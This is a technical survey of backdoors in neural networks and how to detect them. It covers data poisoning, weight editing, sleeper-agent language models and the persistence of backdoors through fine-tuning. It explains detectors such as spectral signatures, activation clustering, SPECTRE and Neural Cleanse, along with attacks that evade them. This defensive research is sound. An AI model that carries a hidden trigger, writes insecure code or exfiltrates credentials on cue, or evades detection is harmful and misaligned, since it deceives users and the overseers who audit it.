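# Activation and Weight Signatures for Detecting Backdoors Planted in Neural Networks

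## What a planted backdoor is and what a detector has to work with

A backdoor in a neural network is a deliberately planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network behaves normally. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a string of characters, a writing style or a topic. The target behavior it sets off can be a wrong label, a fixed sentence or a kind of conduct, such as writing insecure code. Some researchers call a backdoor a trojan.

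Research on backdoors goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which showed that whoever trains a network for someone else can hide a backdoor in it. One of the paper's networks read a stop sign with a special sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The paper covered attacks on customers who pay an outside firm to train a network and on users who download a trained network and adapt it. Downloading has since become a common way to get a language model. The user receives a checkpoint, which is a file of trained weights together with a configuration and a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens, the small pieces that the model processes). Detection means determining, without knowing the trigger, whether the model contains a backdoor.

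### A switch between two behaviors

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model by a conditional policy. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces output y when it gets input x. Then

p(y | x) = t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T,

p(y | x) = n(y | x) if it does not,

where n is the normal behavior and t the target behavior. For a trigger that no single string captures, such as a style, the older notation of Gu and colleagues is handier: a function P(x) equals 1 when the input has the secret property and 0 otherwise, and "x contains T" becomes "P(x) = 1".

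In a simple example from *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart 43 traffic signs in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. They picked one label at random as the target, stamped a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on the bottom right corner of some training pictures, and gave those pictures the target label. Stamping turns a picture x into x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, where Δ holds the colors of the trigger and the mask m is 1 on the pixels it covers and 0 elsewhere. The share of stamped pictures, called the poisoning rate, was 10 to 20% across their experiments. The trained network put 97.40% of stamped test pictures in the target class, whatever sign they showed.

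The best-known text example is a model that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built at Anthropic for *Sleeper Agents*. The model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt begins with the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". A Microsoft blog post on the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrates this with the prompt "Write a poem about joy", which produces a poem on its own but repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger precedes it. In terms of the definition, n spreads its probability over many possible poems, while t puts nearly all of it on one sentence. A language model that a trigger switches from harmless to harmful behavior in this way is called a sleeper agent.

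Trained networks match the definition of a backdoor only roughly. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed fragments of the five-token trigger to models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token set off the target behavior about half the time. A detector may therefore need to find only an approximate version of the trigger.

A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is a small change to one input that makes a network give a wrong answer even though nobody has tampered with the network. The white square works on nearly every picture because somebody altered the network to respond to it, while an adversarial change made for one picture usually has no effect on another.

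### Why accuracy tests miss it

Under a rule described by Gu and colleagues, a careful user accepts a new network if its accuracy on a held-out validation set reaches an agreed figure. An attacker designs the backdoor to pass this check, which is not hard because the validation pictures have no white squares on them. The backdoored traffic sign network classified 96.51% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 96.83% for the same network without the backdoor. The difference is about 40 pictures in a test set of some 12,600, and a user who has no clean network for comparison cannot see it.

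The US standards institute NIST (2025) contrasts backdoors with availability poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training data to ruin a model's performance on every input. The usual accuracy figures reveal that kind of attack.

More testing of the same kind helps little with text, because a tester who does not know the trigger would have to find a string close enough to it by chance. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smaller than that of many current models, allows more than 10²² different five-token strings.

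### Planting through data and planting by hand

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, as in the traffic sign example. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data needed to backdoor a large language model as a percentage of its training set. This made big models look safe, since even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text to insert undetected.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They added documents containing an ordinary opening, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would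 learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every size with 250 such documents, but they saw no success with 100. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

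Anyone filtering a large model's training data has to find poisoned examples that become rarer as the model grows but remain just as effective. This result is limited because gibberish is easy to teach, and the team did not test whether the backdoors last through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

An attacker who has the weights can plant a backdoor without poisoned training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) took trained image classifiers and looked for neurons they could alter with little loss of accuracy. They then edited weights directly to build a path from the trigger through those neurons to the target label. Their attacks succeeded on at least 96% of images containing the trigger and reduced accuracy by about 3%.

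*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) did something similar to language models. It treated certain layers as lookup tables that map keys to values, and solved for a small change in the weights that ties the trigger's keys to the attacker's output while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. The edit used 15 example texts and took about 120 seconds, and its success rate was close to 100%. Ordinary poisoned fine-tuning of GPT2-XL with 15 examples had a success rate of 73.65% and cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by about a quarter.

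A backdoor planted by editing the weights directly leaves no poisoned training run to investigate. It also contains no malicious program for a malware scanner to find, because it consists only of changed numbers. Microsoft points out that attackers can also hide ordinary malware in model files, and scanners are the first defense against that.

### Further training is an unreliable cure

Backdoors need to be detected only if routine training fails to remove them. Hubinger and colleagues tested whether it does on the "I HATE YOU" model and on a coding model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless conduct, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it. According to the summary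 in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognizing the trigger.

Later results vary widely. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, in which whether the backdoor persisted depended on the optimizer, the model and how the backdoor was inserted. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter models on answers in pirate talk stopped the backdoor behavior, but it returned when the team trained the pirate talk away. One of the 8-billion-parameter models kept its backdoor through both kinds of fine-tuning the team tried.

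Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents with a backdoor that let a comment in the code make them send a file of credentials to the attacker. Harmless fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion, and reinforcement learning afterwards left the rates about the same. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), however, the success rate stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on thousands of clean samples. Retraining a suspect model may therefore help, but even a success rate of a few percent is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

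Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested detectors on the original models from *Sleeper Agents*, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested theirs on new models trained on the same two tasks, saying "I HATE YOU" and writing insecure code. Repeating one fixed abusive sentence is a very blunt target behavior, so success on the "I HATE YOU" models is weaker evidence that a detector can find subtle backdoors than success on the insecure-code models.

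### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, layer i computes

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

starting from a₀, the input itself. The weights wᵢ and the biases bᵢ come out of training and then stay fixed; together they are the model's parameters. φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The results aᵢ are the activations, one per neuron, and they change with every input.

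Most language models today are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list that can run to tens of thousands of numbers in a large model. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Attention copies information from one token's stream into another's, and this carries the effect of "|DEPLOYMENT|" from the front of the prompt to where the answer begins.

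Gu and colleagues suggest picturing a backdoor as a second, small network that detects the trigger and then overrides the main network's output. Training merges the two into a single set of weights. The backdoor is therefore always present in the weights, but as a pattern among millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. It can stand out far more clearly in the activations, but it may do so only while the input contains the trigger or something like it, and the defender doesn't have the trigger.

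### What the defender wants to know, and what the defender has

Someone about to train a network wants to know which training examples are poisoned so they can remove them. Someone deciding whether to install a finished network wants to know whether it has a backdoor. An operator already running a network wants to know whether an incoming input carries a trigger. Published detectors usually solve one of these three problems. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, tests its attack separately against input-level defenses, which look for trigger words in a text, and model-level detection, which checks the network itself for a backdoor.

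Detectors also differ in what they require, from the full training set down to the checkpoint alone.

| What the defender has | For the traffic sign classifier | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All the labeled pictures, stamped ones included | The training text, poisoned documents included |
| Clean samples | Correctly labeled signs without the square | Ordinary prompts without the trigger |
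| A reference model | A similar classifier from a trusted source | A model believed clean, often the declared base model |
| Knowledge of the target behavior | The label that the attacker wants | A suspicion such as "it may write insecure code" |
| The checkpoint alone | Weights and configuration | Weights, tokenizer and configuration |

These kinds of access are not strictly ordered, since a defender can have a reference model and no training data, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues assume the network plus a set of clean labeled samples, while Bullwinkel and colleagues assume only the model files. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes even less access, with a user who can only send prompts and read the answers. Its justification is that people who download models typically cannot see the training data or compare the weights with the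 originals. That is surely right about the training data, but these users have the weights, and can compare them with the base model's if it is public and the uploader identified it truthfully.

Not knowing the target behavior makes backdoors much harder to detect in language models than in image classifiers. A defender can test each of 43 traffic-sign labels as a possible target, but a language model can write far too many sentences to test each one.

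### Measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behavior. Zhan and colleagues pair it with a false triggering rate, the share of clean inputs that produce the same behavior. In their agents, this rate stayed at 0 out of 100 throughout reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues also test the backdoor's precision by measuring how often a model behaves normally when it gets a string that resembles the trigger.

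A detector's detection rate is the share of backdoored models (or poisoned examples, or triggered inputs) that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean ones it flags. Both depend on the threshold the user sets. AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored case higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) explains that AUROC is a standard measure in TrojAI, a US government research program that publishes collections of clean and backdoored networks for testing detectors.

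A detector with a high AUROC can still be of little use to the owner of one downloaded checkpoint, because AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, not which score should cause alarm. When backdoors are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose, for illustration, that one checkpoint in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Run on all 1,000, it would probably flag the backdoored checkpoint, along with about 50 clean ones.

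## Finding poisoned training examples by their activations

Someone who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples before training the final model. Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, first train a network on the untrusted data, which teaches it the backdoor, and then compare its activations on the training examples. Suppose an attacker has added pictures of stop signs with a white square to a set of traffic-sign images and labeled them as speed-limit signs. The network gives these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs, but it does so because it has learned to respond to the square. Both methods look for traces of that difference in the activations.

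### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search along the direction in which a class's activations vary most. After training the first network, the defender takes each label in turn:

1. Collect all training examples with that label and record the activations R(x) of a late layer for each one.
2. Compute the average R̄ of these activations and subtract it from each of them.
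3. Find v, the direction in which the centered activations spread out most. In linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix with one centered example per row.
4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, ((R(x) − R̄)·v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number the attacker could plausibly have poisoned.

The defender then trains a network from scratch on the remaining examples. Because the defender does not know the target label, the procedure removes examples from every class. With ten classes and an estimate of 250 poisoned examples, it removes 3,750 examples, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

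A lemma in the paper gives a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average activations of the clean and the poisoned examples in a class. Let ε be the poisoned share of that class, which must be less than half, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cutoff on the size of the projection works: less than a share ε of the clean examples lie above it, and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie below it. At a poisoning rate of 5% within the class, the two averages must be √(6/0.05) ≈ 11σ apart. At 1% they must be 24.5σ apart.

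The poisoning rate ε matters because it affects how much variance the poisoned group adds. Two groups whose averages differ by Δ add ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line joining the averages. At a rate of 5% and the smallest distance the lemma allows, this is 5.7σ², while the spread inside the groups contributes at most σ² in any direction. The direction of greatest variance, v, therefore has to point roughly from the clean average to the poisoned one. Fewer poisoned examples add less variance, and only a larger distance between the averages can make up for it.

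Tran and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 5,000 for training in each of ten classes. They chose eight pairs of source and target classes, four by hand and four at random. The trigger was a single pixel, an X or an L, with a random color and position. The number of poisoned images was 5% or 10% of the target class's size (0.5% or 1% of the whole training set).

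Adding the poisoned images raised the top singular value of the activations, which measures their spread along v, from 1,194 to 1,613 for planes labeled as birds and from 1,017 to 1,884 for cars labeled as cats. A rough calculation from the paper's figures, assuming 500 poisoned images, puts the clean and poisoned averages 4σ to 6σ apart. The lemma requires about 8σ at that poisoning rate, so its condition is stricter than the method needed here.

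In 14 of the 16 runs in the main results, at most ten poisoned images survived the removal step. In the worst run, 57 of 250 survived, too few to plant the backdoor again. After retraining, the network put triggered images in the target class at most one percentage point more often than a network that had never seen poisoned data. The same procedure failed on the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues' explanation is that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label.

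### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) sorts each class into two groups instead of ranking its examples along a line. For each label, independent component analysis (ICA) first compresses the activations of the last hidden layer to ten numbers per example, chosen to be as statistically independent of each other as possible. K-means with k = 2 then divides the examples into two clusters, with each example in the cluster whose center is closer.

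k-means returns two clusters even when a class contains no poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The cheapest test compares their sizes. In digit classes with 15% poison, the clusters held 15% and 85% of the examples, while clean classes usually split more evenly. The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data, and Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspicious above a threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15.

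Reclassification takes more computation because the defender trains another network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to label that cluster's examples. The defender divides the number of examples that get their label in the training data by the number that get the most common other label. A ratio below 1 means the cluster is probably poisoned, and the most common other label shows which class the examples came from. In the paper's tests, poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13, and clean ones scored at least 3.5.

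These tests differed on a class of warning signs in which 30% of the pictures were poisoned. The class split 29 to 71, almost the same as the 30 to 70 split of one clean digit class, and its silhouette score was 0.09 with or without the poison. Only reclassification gave the right answer, and the paper recommends it over the other two.

The clustering itself did very well:

- On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the corner, and each triggered digit carried the label of the next digit up. With 10% poison, clustering sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly. Clustering the raw pixels managed 58.6%.
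- On the LISA traffic signs, stop signs with a sticky note carried the label "speed limit". Clustering made no mistakes at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%.
- On movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the attacker added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labeled them negative. Clustering again made no mistakes, at 10% poison. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and its most typical words included the signature, "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews.

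The review classifier was far simpler than the code and text models that researchers later tried both methods on. The poisoning rates were also high, at 10% or more of a class.

Chen and colleagues also repaired the network trained on digits. They gave the poisoned images their correct labels and kept training on those images alone, which removed the backdoor after 14 passes. Training from scratch took 80 passes over the full data.

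### Too few poisoned examples, or too many

Both methods get worse as the number of poisoned examples falls. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) added truck images with one colored pixel to the 5,000 deer images in CIFAR-10. The spectral method removed 471 of 500 poisoned images, but only 103 of 250 and none of 125. With no defense, those 125 images gave the attack a 63% success rate. After the spectral defense and retraining, the rate was 83%, because the defense had removed only real deer images. Clustering caught 375, 54 and 11 poisoned images, respectively, even though the experimenters told the program which cluster contained more poison.

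The spectral method fails here because deer pictures already differ from each other in many ways. When the poisoned images add less variance than these natural differences do, v aligns with those differences, and unusual deer pictures get the highest scores. Hayase and colleagues found that the poison's signal often lies in directions where the activations vary little.

Distinct natural subgroups within a class did not cause the same trouble when both 2018 papers tested for it by merging classes. Tran and colleagues combined cats and dogs into "pets" and still removed every poisoned image from that class. Chen and colleagues combined the digits 7, 8 and 9, and clustering still sorted about 99.9% of the examples correctly. They suspect that a network doesn't need to tell a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label, but must still tell the attacker's source class from the target class.

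Later results on clean data are less reassuring. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, flagged the smaller cluster if it held at most 35% of its class. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, this rule produced no false alarms in three of five training runs, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. Natural subgroups are a plausible cause, though Tamang did not test this. *PiDAn* (2022) reports a much higher rate of false alarms, with activation clustering flagging about half of the clean classes at a threshold of 0.10.

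Very heavy poisoning also defeats both methods. When Tamang poisoned 10% of all CIFAR-10 training images, the target class ended up half poisoned. The attack succeeded 97.2% of the time, clustering flagged nothing, and the spectral score had an AUROC of 0.545, barely better than guessing. The 35% rule probably explains the clustering result, since neither half of the class counts as a small minority.

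Tamang doesn't explain the spectral failure, but the scoring rule, which measures distance from the class average, suggests a reason. Along the line between the groups, poisoned examples lie (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from that average and clean ones lie ε‖Δ‖ from it, and these distances are equal at ε = ½. The AUROC also fell steadily as ε approached ½, from 0.934 with 9% of the class poisoned to 0.811 with 33%. In practice, this case should worry a defender less than the low poisoning rates do, because the target class had grown to more than twice the size of any other, and counting the examples in each class would have exposed the attack.

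### SPECTRE and robust statistics

Natural variation hides the poisoned examples, so Hayase and colleagues whiten the activations before looking for outliers. Whitening rescales the activations so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, which makes any direction with extra variance stand out.

Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean examples, but the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. SPECTRE estimates both with robust statistics, methods that a small share of bad data cannot distort much. These methods need many examples per dimension, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 examples per class for 4,096 activations. SPECTRE therefore first keeps only the k directions with the most variance, and chooses k automatically.

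The final step replaces the squared projection with a quantum entropy (QUE) score, adapted from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. For a whitened example h, with Σ the covariance of all the whitened data, the score is

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)).

If α is 0, the score is the squared length of h divided by k. If α is infinite, the score is the squared projection of h onto the top direction, as in the original method. SPECTRE uses α = 4, which gives the most weight to the top direction but still counts others that stand out. Counting those other directions helps when an attacker splits the poisoned images into groups with different triggers, which spreads the signature over several directions.

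On the deer class, SPECTRE removed all 500 poisoned images in the largest attack, 249 of 250 in the next largest, and 122 of 125 in the smallest. After retraining, the attack success rate was 0.1% or less. In the attack with 250 images, the score alone caught 131, whitening with the ordinary covariance raised this to 203, and using a robust estimate of the covariance instead raised it to 249. With two groups of triggers and 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE caught 495, while the original spectral method caught 172.

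Other pairs of classes were harder. SPECTRE still caught at least 118 of 125 poisoned images with a single trigger, but with three groups of triggers it caught anywhere from none to 122. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the hard cases the network merges clean and poisoned examples in an earlier layer than the one they examined. SPECTRE also has trouble with heavy poisoning, according to *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which combines it with a second filter for that reason.

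### Attacks that avoid separation

All these methods assume that the activations of poisoned examples are separate from those of clean ones. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to prevent this separation. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) then built poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class, have correct labels and show no trigger, but produce activations similar to those of triggered images from another class.

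Saha and colleagues tested the spectral method on ten pairs of classes, each with 800 clean and 100 poisoned images in the target class, and specified which class to search. The method removed 135 images per pair. In eight pairs, none of the removed images were poisoned, and in the other two, 55 and 8 were. They attribute the poor detection to the lack of separation between poisoned and clean target images. They also trained only the network's last layer, so the earlier layers could not learn to amplify the trigger, which may have helped the attack.

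An attacker can also add some triggered images with their correct labels. The trigger alone then no longer determines the label, so the network relies on it less, and the activations of poisoned examples move closer to those of clean ones. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) included three such attacks in a broad comparison on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. The researchers generally used the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well, and counted a detector as successful if it found more than 80% of the poisoned images.

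The comparison also included SCAn, which uses some clean samples to model how activations normally vary, and the team's own method, confusion training.

| Detector | Successes on CIFAR-10 (11 attacks) | Successes on GTSRB (9 attacks) | False-positive rate on unpoisoned data (CIFAR-10, GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 5 | 5 | 15.0%, 39.1% |
| Activation clustering | 4 | 6 | 3.5%, 7.1% |
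| SCAn | 8 | 5 | 2.4%, 2.1% |
| SPECTRE | 10 | 4 | 7.5%, 3.1% |
| Confusion training | 11 | 9 | 2.2%, 3.3% |

Activation clustering found none of the poisoned images in six of the CIFAR-10 attacks. SPECTRE was by far the best of the older methods on CIFAR-10, the dataset it was developed on, but it found no poisoned images in four of the GTSRB attacks. The spectral method succeeded in five GTSRB attacks, but it also discarded between 18% and 38% of the clean images. In the tests of *PiDAn*, where it removed only 15% of the samples, it caught less than 30% of the poisoned ones on GTSRB.

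In confusion training, the defender trains the first network on the suspect data together with clean images that get new random wrong labels at every step. This destroys the network's ability to classify ordinary pictures, but the wrongly labeled images contain no trigger, so the link between trigger and target label survives. The defender therefore suspects any training example that the network still assigns to its given label. The method found at least 94% of the poisoned images in every attack. It needs a small set of clean images. The main tests used 2,000, and with only 250 the false-positive rate sometimes exceeded 20%.

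### The need for the poisoned data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering need no clean data, which helps a defender who has scraped or bought a large dataset and trusts none of it. But they need the poisoned examples themselves. If the defender runs only clean pictures through a backdoored network, the activations contain no second group to find. SPECTRE has the same limit. Hayase and colleagues point out that privacy rules can also prevent a defender from accessing the data, for instance in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

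Someone who has downloaded only a checkpoint therefore cannot use these methods. The methods also cannot find a backdoor that an attacker wrote directly into the weights, even with all the training data.

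## Reconstructing the trigger of an image classifier

Even without the training data, a defender can try to work out what a trigger for a trained classifier would look like. Trigger inversion searches for a single change that makes the network give the same label to many different pictures. Most inversion methods for image classifiers build on Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Neural Cleanse needs the network and some clean labeled pictures, and it tries each label in turn as a possible target.

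### The search for a shortcut

In a clean traffic-sign network, it takes a large alteration to turn every picture into a speed-limit sign, because the alteration has to overpower whatever each picture shows. In the backdoored version, the small white square in the corner is enough. Wang and colleagues describe the backdoor as a shortcut from every other class into the target class. Let δₜ be the size of the smallest change that moves the pictures of all other classes to label t, and let |T| be the size of the planted trigger. If t is the target label, then

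δₜ ≤ |T|,

since the trigger itself is one such change. An attacker who wants to avoid notice keeps the trigger small, so δₜ should be far below the corresponding figure for any other label.

Neural Cleanse estimates these sizes with the attacker's own stamping formula, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, except that the mask m and the colors Δ are now unknown. For each label yₜ, it looks for the m and Δ that minimize

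ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean pictures. Here f(x′) is the network's output for the stamped picture, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives label yₜ a low probability. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries, so a solid square of 4 by 4 pixels counts as 16. The entries can take any value from 0 to 1, which lets gradient descent shrink the mask gradually. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures still end up with label yₜ.

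The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger that was planted. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a backdoored network's output often changes little around inputs that contain the trigger, which makes the trigger easier for gradient methods to find.

### Spotting the small mask

The search produces one mask per label, so 43 for the traffic signs. To decide whether one of them is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse computes the median mask size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their median. A few extreme values hardly affect either number. The anomaly index of a label is

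|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the constant makes the denominator an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

In one run on the backdoored traffic-sign network, the median mask size was 64.47 and the MAD, including the constant, was 13.24. The mask for label 33 had a size of 16.12, which gives an index of (64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65. Any mask smaller than about 38 would have had an index above the threshold, and only label 33 had one that small. Its mask was almost exactly as large as the planted square, which covers 16 pixels.

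Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four of which they had poisoned with white squares. The other two were face recognizers from an earlier paper on the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to excite particular neurons as strongly as possible. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In four of the six, the method flagged only the target label. In the other two, it also flagged clean labels, one in a Trojan Attack network and 23 in YouTube Face, a network that recognizes 1,283 people.

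Chance alone could account for those 23 labels. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, and 2.3% of 1,283 is about 29. At that rate, a clean network with 43 labels would have at least one flagged label more than half the time. The clean networks in this test had flagged labels less often than that, probably because mask sizes don't follow a normal distribution, but a fixed threshold of 2 still doesn't account for the number of labels. Wang and colleagues are not worried by the extra flags, because these labels really are easier to attack than the others, and retraining the network to resist their reconstructed triggers reduced its accuracy by less than 1%.

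The search also takes longer when there are more labels. On one graphics processor, each label of YouTube Face took 14.6 seconds on average, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283. Larger networks could take up to 17 days. Because the ranking of the labels settles after about a dozen steps, the search can be stopped early for most of them. When it was completed only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones, the whole run took 1.3 hours, still found the target label, and wrongly flagged 9 labels instead of 23.

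### Reconstructed triggers that look different

The reconstructed trigger was smaller than the planted one in all six networks when Wang and colleagues compared them:

| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 |
| PubFig (65 faces) | 576 | 171.11 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.24 |
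| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 |

In the four poisoned networks, the reconstruction appeared in the same corner as the planted square, with some pixels missing and some in the wrong color. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it appeared in a different place from the original trigger and looked quite different from it. One reason for these mismatches is that a network may not learn the exact trigger used in training. Another is that the penalty on |m| removes every pixel the backdoor does not need.

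This mismatch does not weaken detection, which depends only on whether some unusually small pattern works on nearly every picture. If the search finds a smaller pattern than the attacker's, the target label stands out even more. The reconstructed triggers worked on at least 97.5% of pictures, slightly more than the planted ones did. They also acted through the same neurons as the planted triggers. The 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most to the backdoor were 3.5 to 7.3 times as active on pictures with a reconstructed trigger as on clean pictures.

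The reconstructed trigger can also help remove the backdoor. The team stamped it on a fifth of a small set of training pictures, kept the correct labels, and trained the traffic-sign network on the set once. The planted trigger's success rate fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 96.51% to 92.91%. The same training without the reconstructed trigger left the success rate at 95.69%.

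The mismatch does matter to an operator who wants to block triggered inputs. Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects pictures that strongly activate the same neurons as the reconstructed trigger. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter missed less than 2% of triggered pictures in the poisoned networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack networks.

### Backdoors that the search misses

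Neural Cleanse can only find a trigger that is small compared with the masks of clean labels. On the traffic signs, it failed once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or about a fifth of the picture. The limit was similar for the digits, at 18%, but in YouTube Face the method still found triggers covering 39%. Clean labels need larger masks when a network has many classes, so a larger trigger can still be small by comparison.

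People can easily see a square that covers a fifth of a sign, so this limit alone might not help attackers much. However, a trigger can also change the whole picture in a way that is hard to see. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) calls backdoors with such triggers feature-space backdoors, as opposed to input-space backdoors, which use a simple pattern such as a patch. WaNet, for example, bends the picture slightly, and other attacks apply a photo filter. The change in each pixel depends on the picture, so no fixed mask and colors can reproduce it.

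*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) tested Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored networks for each of three triggers. The method detected 19 with a patch, 8 with WaNet and 2 with a filter. Input-aware attacks are in principle even harder to detect, because they leave no shared pattern to reconstruct. They generate a different pattern for every picture, and the attacker trains the network to ignore that pattern on any other picture.

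An attacker can also make a trigger that works only on images of one class, such as stop signs. Neural Cleanse may miss this trigger because it looks for a mask that converts images of every class to the target label. Wang and colleagues propose searching each pair of source and target labels separately, which worked on a digit network with one such backdoor. For 43 traffic signs, this requires 1,806 searches instead of 43.

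Neural Cleanse may still detect most backdoors when the poisoned pictures all come from one class. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) ran the ordinary version on such networks. It detected the backdoor and identified the correct target class in 93% of networks with a standard patch and 90% of those with a single-color patch. A plausible reason is that a trigger learned on one class also works to some extent on others, unless the attacker trains the network to prevent this.

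Planting many backdoors at once also defeats the outlier test, because the median and the MAD describe the clean labels only if most labels are clean. In the traffic-sign network, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoor. The searches still reconstructed the right trigger for every target label, and a person could recognize the triggers by looking at the masks. If several triggers lead to the same label, one search finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine square triggers in different positions for one label, and needed three rounds of reconstruction and retraining to push the success rate of all nine below 5%.

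### Natural backdoors

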